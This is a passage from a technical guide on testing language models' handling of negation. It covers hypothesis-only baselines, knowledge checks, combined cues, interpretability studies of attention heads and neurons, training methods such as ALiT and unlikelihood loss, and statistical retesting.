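It also helps to include contradictions without any negative word, such as replacing Lisbon with Porto. Hasan and colleagues did something similar in their benchmark. Some of their questions without negation expect "yes" and others expect "no", so their main comparison doesn't depend on negation. The blank-filling test with "very" in place of "not" guards against a related problem, that a model may react to any added word.

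Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy items, which their baseline got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. ESIM, the entailment model that confused John with Peter, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI items and 71.3% on the hard ones, and 86.2% and 59.3% on MNLI. Deleting the easy items is a poor remedy, because if the tester removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

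### Pairs written by a language model

Asking a language model to write the pairs makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI workers received. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, against 72% on SNLI. In Mistral's hypotheses, 94% of the uses of "not" were in contradictions. GPT-4 often used the word "swimming", which signalled contradiction 92% of the time. In each dataset, ten such words were enough to classify more than 60% of the hypotheses.

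Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, a slightly higher rate than for SNLI, so checking pairs one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Even the carefully designed eight-cell test in the previous section has the same weakness, because Ana is always in the premise and every hypothesis about Marta is neutral. A baseline that sees only the hypothesis could learn that "Marta" means neutral and get all four of those cells right. Guessing would get half of the Ana cells right, for a total of 75%. Adding premises about Marta removes the cue.

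| Premise | Ana was born in Lisbon | Ana was not born in Lisbon | Marta was born in Lisbon | Marta was not born in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Lisbon | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| Ana was not born in Lisbon | contradiction | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| Marta was born in Lisbon | neutral | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| Marta was not born in Lisbon | neutral | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

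Each hypothesis now has one entailment, one contradiction and two neutral pairs. A model that sees only the hypothesis can score at most 50%, which it gets by always answering "neutral".

The hypothesis-only baseline measures different things in different models. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that cues in the wording come from a labelled dataset, whereas a bias towards known facts comes from pretraining. A thorough test checks for both. A classifier trained on the tester's own hypotheses detects the cues, and asking a chat model whether the hypothesis alone is true, as McKenna and colleagues did, detects the stored facts.

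### Missing knowledge

Some wrong labels come from missing facts. For example, a model that doesn't know Lisbon is in Portugal may fail to label "Ana was born in Lisbon" as entailing "Ana was born in Portugal". The tester can ask "Is Lisbon in Portugal?" in a new conversation and report accuracy separately for the items whose facts the model knows.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, built this check into a test of negated questions. The model reads a passage and answers a question, such as who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. It then answers the same question with "did not". When Mistral 7B gave "Jimi Hendrix" both times, Kim and colleagues counted a case of "negation blindness", since the first answer proved that the model had found the fact. If *V*₊ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without "not", *V*₋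 is the set for which it gives that same answer with "not", and *Q* is the set of all questions, their score is

BLD = |*V*₊ ∩ *V*₋| / |*Q*|.

The knowledge check affects only the numerator. A model that passes the check on fewer questions has fewer chances to be counted as blind, which lowers its score. Dividing by |*V*₊| instead gives the share of known answers that the model repeats. The last column of the table shows this share for their yes/no questions.

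| Model | Correct without "not" | BLD | Share of known answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 75.8% | 30.9% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 38.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 31.7% | 34.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.2% | 49.7% | 55.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT has the least negation blindness on these questions. But of the answers each model knew, Mistral repeated the fewest. The published percentages fit a set of 356 questions, so the two models' BLD scores differ by only three questions. The yes/no format also complicates the results, because a model that answers "yes" to everything counts as blind.

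The answer format mattered for every model. Mistral's BLD was 67.1% when it chose from four options and 27.8% when it answered freely. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to reason for longer did better than the ordinary version on free answers, with a BLD of 17.4% against 46.9%, and the two had similar accuracy on the questions without "not". This suggests that at least some repeated answers don't come from an inability to understand "not".

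Yoon and colleagues calculate repeat rates only over the questions that a model first got right, which is the better denominator. The eight models got between 32% and 54% of the original questions right, so the repeat rates cover only the part of the benchmark that each model knew. Yoon and colleagues also found that a model repeats its answer more often when it is more confident in the original. Kim and colleagues found more repetition for better-known answers, especially in the most popular quarter.

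A knowledge check removes the items that the model couldn't answer and therefore keeps those on which memory influences its answers most, so the error rate on the remaining items may overstate how often the model would repeat an answer about someone obscure. If the people are invented and the premise supplies every fact, the tester only needs to check that the model labels the unedited pair correctly.

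### Several cues at once

Checking one cue at a time can make a model look less biased than it is. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.1 on single cues, using 3,000 MNLI pairs per cue, split equally among the three labels. An unbiased model would answer "entailment" about a third of the time. GPT-5.1 did so for 43.1% of pairs with many shared words, 40.7% with very similar meanings, 39.5% with a word like "might" and 39.4% with a much shorter hypothesis. The share was higher, at 58.9%, when the premise gave a mostly male occupation and the hypothesis was about a man.

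They then built 6,000 pairs that have all five features, again with equal numbers of each label, and another 6,000 with three of the five. A revised version of the study gives these accuracies, with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
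| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The labels may explain part of the fall. In the neutral pairs, somebody with a unisex name, such as Alex, has a mostly male job, and the hypothesis is about what "he" might do. Sun and colleagues label these neutral because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would take "he" to be Alex, and the prompt doesn't tell the model how to treat the pronoun. A model that took "he" to be Alex and made no other mistakes would score 66.7%. The pronoun can't explain the whole fall, because the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments.

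Cues that point to different labels can mask each other's effects. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% on pairs that combined a cue for "entailment" with a cue for "neutral", and 64.9% and 61.2% on pairs with only one of them. The differences are small, but a plain negated pair also contains conflicting cues. In "Ana was not born in Lisbon", the shared words favour "entailment" and the "not" favours "contradiction", so a model could get it right because one cue outweighed the other. A tester should vary the cues independently and check how the errors change.

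| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Use random premises, then replace famous names with invented ones | "Entailment" is commoner when the model calls the hypothesis true on its own, and rarer with invented names |
| Word frequency | Run each pair in both directions and exchange the names | Wrong "entailment" answers cluster where the hypothesis has the commoner wording |
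| "Not" read as contradiction | Put "not" in an irrelevant clause of one sentence, and in other pairs in both sentences | The model labels either kind of entailment a contradiction |
| Cues in the hypothesis | Train a classifier on the hypotheses alone | It beats the share of the commonest label on new items |
| Missing knowledge | Ask for the needed fact in a separate conversation | Errors are rare on items whose facts the model knows |
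| Several cues together | Vary shared words, length and words like "might" independently | Errors increase as cues for the same wrong label accumulate |

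## Find out why the model repeats the answer

Controls can rule out explanations, but they can't show how the model produced its answer. A model that writes "Lisbon" after "Ana was born in Lisbon. Ana was not born in" may have missed the "not", or it may have processed the "not" but followed a stronger tendency. These faults need different fixes. A tester can look for the difference inside a model whose weights are public, as two studies from 2026 did.

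Both rely on the same picture of a model, in which it processes a prompt in a few dozen *layers*. At each word, a layer's *attention heads* fetch information from earlier words, and its *neurons* then transform that information. At the end, the model gives every possible next word a score, and the difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An *intervention* changes something partway through this process, for example by switching off a head or giving it the output it had on another prompt. If the answer changes, that part of the model helped produce the original answer.

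### Reacting to "not" and still answering wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. A typical negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its affirmative partner replaces "not" with "indeed". Each pair comes with two fixed answers, here "dog" and "frog". The model is right if it scores the correct one higher, so guessing gets 50%. The six models were open, had roughly 7 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

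Accuracy doesn't show whether "not" had any effect, so Zhou and colleagues added a measure they call *sensitivity*. Let *y*₊ be the right answer to the affirmative prompt and *y*₋ the right answer to the negated one, and let P₊ and P₋ be the model's probabilities after each prompt. Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

log [P₋(*y*₋) / P₋(*y*₊)] > log [P₊(*y*₋) / P₊(*y*₊)].

A pair counts as sensitive if adding "not" moves the odds towards the right answer. Suppose that after "Ana was born in Lisbon. She was born in" a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 90% and "Porto" 1%. After "Ana was not born in Lisbon. She was born in" it gives "Lisbon" 30% and "Porto" 10%. The odds of Porto against Lisbon have risen thirtyfold, from 1:90 to 1:3, so the pair counts as sensitive. But the model's answer is still wrong, because it gives "Lisbon" three times the probability of "Porto".

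The last column of the table gives accuracy on negated prompts after an intervention described below.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
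| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because even a tiny shift in the right direction counts. To check that the shifts weren't random, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers in each pair with arbitrary words, 500 times per model. The average shift was larger with the real answers in nearly every trial (p < 0.002).

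It is still unclear how much of the shift comes from "not", because "indeed" may also make "frog" more likely, much as "really" made masked models copy more in the blank-filling tests. Testing a version of each prompt with neither word would separate the two effects. The choice of answers matters less. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and wrong answers per prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy on affirmative prompts.

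### Heads that favour the associated word

If a model registers "not" and still prefers "frog", a later step in the computation must be pushing it back towards that answer. Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers might retrieve "amphibian" from the prompt and promote words that usually go with it. To test this, they restricted the heads at the last word of the prompt. From a chosen layer onwards, these heads could attend only to that word and to the marker that opens every text, which carries no content, so they could bring in nothing more from the prompt. The restriction is fairly gentle, since these two positions already received 64–80% of the attention.

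Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points in all six models. The best starting layer was always past the halfway point, where accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to normal. The late heads therefore contribute little on affirmative prompts and lower accuracy somewhat on negated ones.

The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. A tester who copies the method should choose the layer on one half of the items and measure accuracy on the other half. The intervention also left about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the late heads aren't the only cause.

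Researchers can use OLMo 2's public checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to study when the habit arises. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose and levelled off, although it was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. It seems to learn which words go together before it learns when "not" should override the association. More negation in the training text might not fix this, since Kassner and Schütze's BERT failed to learn the rule from an artificial language in which half the sentences were negated.

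### Two ways to represent "not Y"

A model might get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" by promoting all animals and then pushing down the amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call *suppression*. Or it might first build a representation of "not an amphibian" as its own concept, which then promotes mammals. They call this *construction*.

In Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly by layer 4, from the model's state at "amphibian", whether a "not" had come before it. Around layer 14, attention heads carried information to the end of the prompt. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling heads around layer 17 raised it, so the later heads work against the "not" that the earlier ones help process.

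To see what the middle heads contribute, Zhou and colleagues translated their outputs into words. For "not gas" the outputs promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". The researchers then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check whether any of the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers expressed "not Y". It found such a word in more than 80% of the examples, and it found words related to Y itself among the most demoted words in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct the meaning of "not Y" and suppress Y, and that construction matters more.

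The gap between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hit for construction is easier to get by chance. One matching word among up to 90 counts as a hit, and far more words are incompatible with "in Asia" than are closely related to it. Running the same annotation on the affirmative prompts would show how often chance hits occur. A closer inspection of about 20 examples in Llama found features that promote the right answer in only eight. The evidence that the middle layers matter is much stronger, because interventions there changed the answers.

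### Repeated answers in eight models

To measure whether models repeat their answers when a question is negated, Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks and negated them by rule with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous and negated the whole original. Of 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions, 105,048 passed. The researchers used half of these to score eight models, and Luna also judged the answers.

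Models that had answered the original question correctly repeated that answer in 37–71% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was of the right kind 87–98% of the time, such as another city when the question asked for a capital. The table gives the repeat rates for four of the six benchmarks and each model's average over all the benchmarks it was tested on. Llama and OLMo were not tested on the two benchmarks that use images.

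| Model | PopQA (facts) | RippleEdits (facts, as sentences to complete) | PhantomWiki (invented people) | SynthWorlds (invented names) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 33.6% | 65.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 68.9% | 49.6% | 57.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 55.2% | 29.9% | 57.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.6% | 47.5% | 36.7% | 75.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
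| OLMo 3 7B | 43.8% | 68.0% | 34.7% | 69.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 65.1% | 39.7% |

The two right-hand benchmarks matter most for a test built on premises. Their people and names are invented and the prompt supplies the documents, so a model can't have remembered the answer. All eight models still repeated more than half of their SynthWorlds answers. (SynthWorlds contributes only 840 of the 105,048 pairs, so its column is the least precise.)

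The tendency to repeat confident answers was stronger in some open models than in others. Yoon and colleagues find the tendency surprising, since a model that can answer a question well should be able to identify what to exclude.

They also found that each model has favourite replies to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" whenever it is asked what is *not* the capital of some country will be right about Spain but wrong about France. For each model and benchmark, they compared questions whose original answer was a favourite with all other questions. In 42 of 44 comparisons, the model changed its answer less often when the original answer was a favourite. The model may also give its favourite answers with high confidence, so the two effects could overlap.

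### The negation signal and the three changes that follow it

To trace the mechanism, Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, using pairs on which it had changed its answer. They replaced parts of the model's internal state on the negated prompt with the same parts from the original prompt and checked how the answer changed. Information about "not" went first to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then, in the middle layers, from there to the last word of the prompt. Very little went to the last word directly.

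The word "not" changed the model's state at the last word in much the same direction, whatever the question was about. The average similarity to the mean change was 0.853, where 1 means an identical direction. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the *negation signal*. Subtracting it from the state brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they left the state unchanged. In the other models, at the layer they chose for the comparison, subtracting the signal raised this rate from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. It had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where subtracting the signal at an earlier layer had more effect.

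Three changes follow the signal, which "What is not the capital of Spain?" can illustrate:

- Heads that read "Spain" and fetch "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain". In one of them the share of attention fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of" and support cities in general.
- A small set of neurons promotes particular cities, such as Paris. Their favourites stay similar even when the original answer is different.

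The model therefore weakens its recall of Madrid and makes an answer of the same kind that it favours more likely. It does not seem to retrieve Madrid, mark it as excluded and pick from the rest. Interventions support parts of this account. When Yoon and colleagues returned 256 selected neurons to their values on the original prompt, the log probability of the original answer rose by 4.05 and that of the new one fell by 2.47. Doing the same with random neurons had almost no effect.

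Calling them neurons that promote the alternative is a little misleading, though, because they mostly suppressed the old answer when the changes that "not" caused in them were doubled. Doubling lowered the log probability of the old answer by 8.26 and that of the new answer by 1.06.

### What goes wrong when the answer stays the same

The same changes appear in the failures, but they are weaker. The head's attention to "Spain" fell from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer, and to 8.6% when it didn't. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failures. Removing what the heads fetched from words like "Spain" left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the neurons' changes left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%. In the three other models they examined, doing both left between 54% and 67% unchanged.

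The correction was often present but too weak, and making it stronger fixed about two failures in five. Most of the remaining failures have some other cause. A direct test did not support the idea that confident answers survive because the model recalls them more strongly. In all four models, the recall heads supported the original answer no more in failures than in successes, and in Gemma 3 4B they supported it clearly less. The link between confidence and repetition is therefore still only a correlation.

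### Training for a correction that grows with confidence

Yoon and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. The method uses the change that "not" already causes in the model's scores and exaggerates it. Let *s*(*x*) be the untrained model's scores for the first piece of the answer to question *x*, and *x*′ the negated question. The target scores are

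*t* = *s*(*x*) + β[*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)], with β ≥ 1.

With β = 1, the target scores are the model's current scores for the negated question. The method uses the smallest β for which some other word beats the original answer by as much as the original answer beat its closest rival. Suppose that, when asked where Ana was born, a model scores Lisbon 10 and Porto 6, a lead of 4. When asked where she was *not* born, it scores Lisbon 8 and Porto 7. The "not" lowered Lisbon's score by 2 and raised Porto's by 1, but Lisbon still leads. The target scores are 10 − 2β for Lisbon and 6 + β for Porto, so Porto leads by 4 when β is 8/3. A larger original lead requires a larger β, which the method caps at 20.

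Training then minimises

D(*p*(· | *x*′) ‖ softmax(*t*)) + 4*L*,

where *p* is the trained model's distribution and D measures how far it lies from the target. The term *L* penalises any change in the answers to the original questions. No one has to write the right answers, because the targets come from the model itself.

They trained Gemma 3 12B this way on 14,951 PopQA pairs and compared the result with three standard methods. Supervised training teaches the model a specific replacement answer, taken from another question. Unlikelihood training, which Hosseini and colleagues had used on BERT, only lowers the probability of the old answer. Preference training (DPO) rewards the replacement over the old answer. In the table, diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each kind of question, and general ability is the average score on four ordinary benchmarks.

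| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five sets | Right kind of answer, other five | Diversity, other five | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Preference | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

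Preference training did best on changed answers but gave the wrong kind of answer almost half the time, so that measure alone would be misleading. Supervised training kept the right kind of answer but made the model repeat a few stock replies. ALiT did reasonably well on every measure.

ALiT did much less for the hardest questions, those whose original answer is also the reply the model favours. It raised the share of changed answers on these from 34.2% to 40.2%, while supervised training cut the share to 18.8%. On the other questions, ALiT reached 67.1%. Both ALiT figures are below its overall rates of 85–97%, so this comparison must weight the questions differently, and the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

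The other five sets used the same four forms of negation and the same rules for inserting them, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary negated sentences. A changed answer also isn't always correct. If somebody has two occupations, swapping one for the other counts as a success. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues removed PhantomWiki questions with several right answers, but they describe no such step for PopQA.

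### Where the two accounts differ

Zhou and colleagues describe a model that works out "not Y" correctly, but a separate shortcut then overrides the result. Yoon and colleagues locate the fault in the correction itself, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude. The first account suggests weakening the late heads, and the second suggests strengthening the correction.

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian" rules out a whole class and leaves another, so a concept like "mammal" is useful. "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out only one city, and no ready-made concept covers the rest. We would expect more construction with the first kind of prompt and more suppression with the second, and the studies found this.

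They may also be describing the same heads differently. A late head that reads "Spain" and fetches "Madrid" looks like a shortcut when it is active after "not", and like suppression when its activity falls. But the effect sizes don't fit this explanation neatly. Removing the recall of five heads fixed only about 5% of the failures in Gemma 3 12B, whereas restricting all late heads raised accuracy by up to 21 points in the models Zhou and colleagues tested. The second intervention covers many more heads, and its score only measures which of two fixed words ranks higher. Running both interventions on the same model and prompts would show whether the accounts conflict.

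Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues isolate the simplest case of copying, in which the forbidden word appears in the premise. Zhou and colleagues' prompts mention the amphibian but not the frog. Yoon and colleagues include supplied documents, but their main analysis of heads and neurons averages them with remembered facts. After "Ana was born in Lisbon. Ana was not born in", a head could copy "Lisbon" from the premise, and it might respond differently to "not" than a head that recalls a capital.

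### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

Hardly anyone would ask this question. Luna's instructions were to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness", so odd questions passed by design. A person might assume the "not" was a typing error and answer "Madrid", but the score would count the same reply from a model as a failure. If the model makes the same assumption, that would also explain why it repeats confident answers more often, since the better an answer fits the question without "not", the more the "not" looks like a mistake.

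People also find such sentences awkward at first. "A robin is not a" comes from a 1983 experiment that *What BERT is not* (2019) turned into a test for BERT. The experiment measured a brain response that is stronger for unexpected words. In affirmative sentences the response was weaker for true endings, but after "A robin is not a" it was still weaker for "bird". The test also has a second set of sentences that people might really say, and *Life after BERT* gives "Rockets and missiles aren't very fast" as an example.

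Odd wording can't explain all the errors, because the six open models also got about half the prompts wrong when the wording was reasonable, as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A tester can measure how many errors come from odd wording by using prompts that give the "not" a purpose. These could be instructions ("Name a city that is not the capital of Spain") or follow the method of Kletz and colleagues, which uses a context sentence to make the repeated word plainly wrong. If a model passes these tests but fails the bare question, it probably treats the "not" as a mistake.

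The choice of Luna as judge is a smaller worry. On 240 of Gemma's answers, Luna agreed with the majority of three people in 98% of its decisions about repetition. However, Luna was also one of the eight models under test, and the check included none of its own answers.

### Reasoning first, and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues read off the scores for the next word, so their models could not reason before answering. Yoon and colleagues do not say whether their models could, although the closed ones are capable of it. Allowing reasoning could matter a great deal, as it did for Qwen 2.5 7B in the test by Kim and colleagues. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on made 30 of 40 open models read "some" and "or" more literally, with no change to their weights. The Madrid question needs a more literal reading of "not", but the result may not extend to that word.

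Claude Sonnet 5 repeated about 40% of its answers above, but it scored perfectly on the logic problems of Bao and colleagues, which is the strongest reason to think current models can handle "not". Shuffling the rules changed its answer in 1% of cases and never changed GPT-5.6 Sol's, while the three weaker open models changed theirs in 54–67%. Since Sonnet 5 can handle negation, it more likely repeated the capitals because of how it interpreted the question or because it answered too fast.

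Asking for intermediate steps also helped the open models. Bao and colleagues tested them on 44 programs and told them to state the value of each item before answering. Accuracy rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, from 49% to 62% for Llama 3 8B and from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 32B.

Stronger models also do better at judging negated sentences. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit of ethical decisions, open models disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, and commercial models did so much less often. The audit presents this as a failure to suppress "rob the store", but a model that tends to disagree with whatever it reads would produce the same numbers. The open models endorsed actions worded with a plain "should" only 29% of the time, so they apparently disagreed with about 71% of those statements too.

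The evidence about mechanisms comes from open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run these interventions on much stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

### From completions to labels and changed names

The closest evidence on whether any of this applies when the model has to choose a label comes from Doan and colleagues, who tested seven models. They also recorded how often adding or removing "not" in the relevant premise moved the model's preference between true and false the right way, which is the same idea as sensitivity. Granite 4.1 8B moved the right way in 99.4% of cases but got only 71.6% of the labels right, a pattern much like that of the completion models. Llama 3.1 8B moved the right way in only 75.5% of cases, and Gemma 2 9B in 40.6%, which is worse than chance. In Zhou and colleagues' completions, sensitivity was above 97% for both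 of these families. The versions and prompts differ, but a high score on completions doesn't guarantee a high score on labels.

Doan and colleagues looked for the parts of the internal state that decide the answer in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, two models that did well on the labels. They found one signal for whether the premise and the claim describe the same event, and another for whether both are affirmative or both negated. To test this, they took prompts in which no premise matched the claim and inserted both signals from other prompts. The model then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in 63–99% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% when they inserted only one.

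The agreement signal found using "did not" also worked for "never" and "failed to", so it doesn't depend on the word "not". Accuracy can still depend on that word, as Hasan and colleagues saw when they compared "incorrect" with "not correct".

The event signal is the one that would separate Ana from Marta. Mitra and colleagues attributed older networks' confusion of names to nearly identical word vectors, whereas these two models seem to make the comparison explicitly. The signal is less reliable on real text. In pairs from MNLI, switching it off turned a definite answer into "cannot be determined" 78–89% of the time, but switching it on produced the right definite answer only 64–66% of the time. The paper suggests that matching events may be an important bottleneck there. It also counts two events as the same only when their subject, verb and object are identical, so a model could pass by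 comparing strings.

For changed names, a tester can define a sensitivity of the same kind without looking inside the model. It is the share of pairs for which

log [P(neutral) / P(entailment)]

rises when "Marta" replaces "Ana" in the hypothesis "Ana was born in Lisbon". If this share is high and recall for neutral is low, the model notices the new name but doesn't let it decide the label, and the tester should look at the prompt and the label words before concluding that the model confuses the two people. If the share is near 50%, the name probably isn't reaching the answer at all. As with "not", a harmless edit such as "Ana was indeed born in Lisbon" shows how far the odds move when nothing relevant has changed.

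## Retest after training a model on negation

If a model fails on items containing "not", training it on more negated examples will usually raise its score on those items. The model may have learned to compare the two sentences, or it may have a *shifted bias*, meaning it has replaced one wrong rule with another that fits the training examples.

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) produced the clearest case of a shifted bias in *This is not a Dataset*. They generated 381,300 sentences such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds", along with versions in which an unrelated noun such as "human bodies" replaces the right one. They then trained Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, to answer "True" or "False". After training on negated sentences alone, it got about 96% of new negated sentences right but only 4.5% of affirmative ones. Guessing would get about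 half right, so a score that low means that the model could tell which nouns belong together but reversed the answer. It had learned to answer "False" when the nouns were connected, and it still did so when the sentence had no "never". Training on affirmative sentences alone produced the opposite bias, with 95.7% right on affirmative sentences and about 6% on negated ones.

Four kinds of item can reveal a shifted bias, and the tester should run them before and after training:

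- **Affirmative items.** These include the plain repetition of "Ana was born in Lisbon" and the pair with "not" in both sentences, which is also an entailment. If recall for entailment falls, the model has probably learned to reject more hypotheses.
- **Other forms of negation.** García-Ferrero and colleagues also trained Vicuna on affirmative sentences plus one kind of negation, including sentences with "never". It scored 96.0% on that kind and 44.5% on sentences with phrases like "in no context". Sullivan, in *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, found that models trained on entailment data ignore a negation placed in front of the whole hypothesis, as in "It is not true that Ana was born in Lisbon".
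- **Changed names.** "Marta was not born in Lisbon" must stay neutral. A model trained only on negated copies of the premise may learn that any "not" means contradiction.
- **A different way of asking.** If the training used blanks, the retest should ask for labels, and the reverse.

A model trained on negation also needs retesting on ordinary tasks. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports gains on negation tests from as few as 10,000 training examples, and larger gains from more examples, but with a loss of general ability.

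Comparing averages before and after training hides the items that got worse. It is better to count the items that training fixed, *f*, and those that it broke, *b*, in each group. McNemar's test, which Rezaei and Blanco use on their own models, then calculates

(*f* − *b*)² / (*f* + *b*).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if training made no difference. If training fixed 30 items and broke 10, the value is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, so the gain is probably real. The 10 broken items are still worth reading.

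### Lowering the probability of the copied word

Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT in 2021 to avoid the error that a copy test measures. A program took sentences from Wikipedia, used their grammatical structure to add or remove a negation, and chose a word to hide. BERT's input was the original sentence followed by the changed one with the word hidden, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ____". If the first sentence is true, "soul" makes the second one false. A reviewer checked 100 of the program's sentences and found 94 correct.

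The first loss, called *unlikelihood*, lowers the probability of that word. If *x* is the whole text and *u* the word to avoid, the training minimises

−log(1 − *p*(*u* | *x*)).

The loss is 2.3 when the model gives "soul" a probability of 0.9, and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The formula does not specify which word should replace "soul".

On its own, this loss could teach the model never to repeat a word from the previous sentence. So Hosseini and colleagues also gave it pairs in which the second sentence is an exact copy of the first, and used a second loss to keep its predictions there as they were:

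Σ *p*₀(*w*) log [*p*₀(*w*) / *p*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over all words *w*, *p*₀ is the probability before training and *p* the probability now. The sum is zero when nothing has changed. They applied the same loss to ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so that the model would not forget how to predict words in general. They tried the unlikelihood loss without the preceding true sentence as well, and errors on the largest set of negated facts stayed at about 21.5%.

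The table gives the share of negated facts, without any premise, for which the top prediction was still the word that "not" rules out.

| Negated facts | Original BERT | Second loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded quiz questions | 8.61% | 4.97% | 2.10% |
| Common knowledge | 2.24% | 1.19% | 0.73% |
| General facts (the largest set) | 21.42% | 21.77% | 11.86% |
| Births and deaths | 3.76% | 3.99% | 1.10% |

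Accuracy on the affirmative facts barely moved, which rules out the simplest shifted bias. In the middle column, which serves as a control, more than half of the improvement on the first two sets appeared without any penalty on copied words, so only the last two rows are clear evidence for the unlikelihood loss. Some of the new answers are odd. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ____", the model's answer changed from "Paris" to "vain", which completes a familiar phrase.

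The same settings brought no improvement with BERT-large, a larger model. A training rate ten times higher reduced errors on the largest set from 22.97% to 20.86%, but it also lowered accuracy on that set's affirmative facts from 30.76% to 28.41%.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained the improved model on entailment data and tested it on the negated pairs from Hossain and colleagues. The ranges show the variation across three training runs.

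| Dataset | Ordinary pairs, BERT | Ordinary pairs, both losses | Negated pairs, BERT | Negated pairs, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.04% | 69.68% | 65.47% ± 3.63 | 74.47% ± 0.29 |
| SNLI | 89.47% | 89.00% | 44.18% ± 0.67 | 45.96% ± 0.41 |
| MNLI | 82.95% | 84.31% | 60.62% ± 1.32 | 60.89% ± 0.31 |

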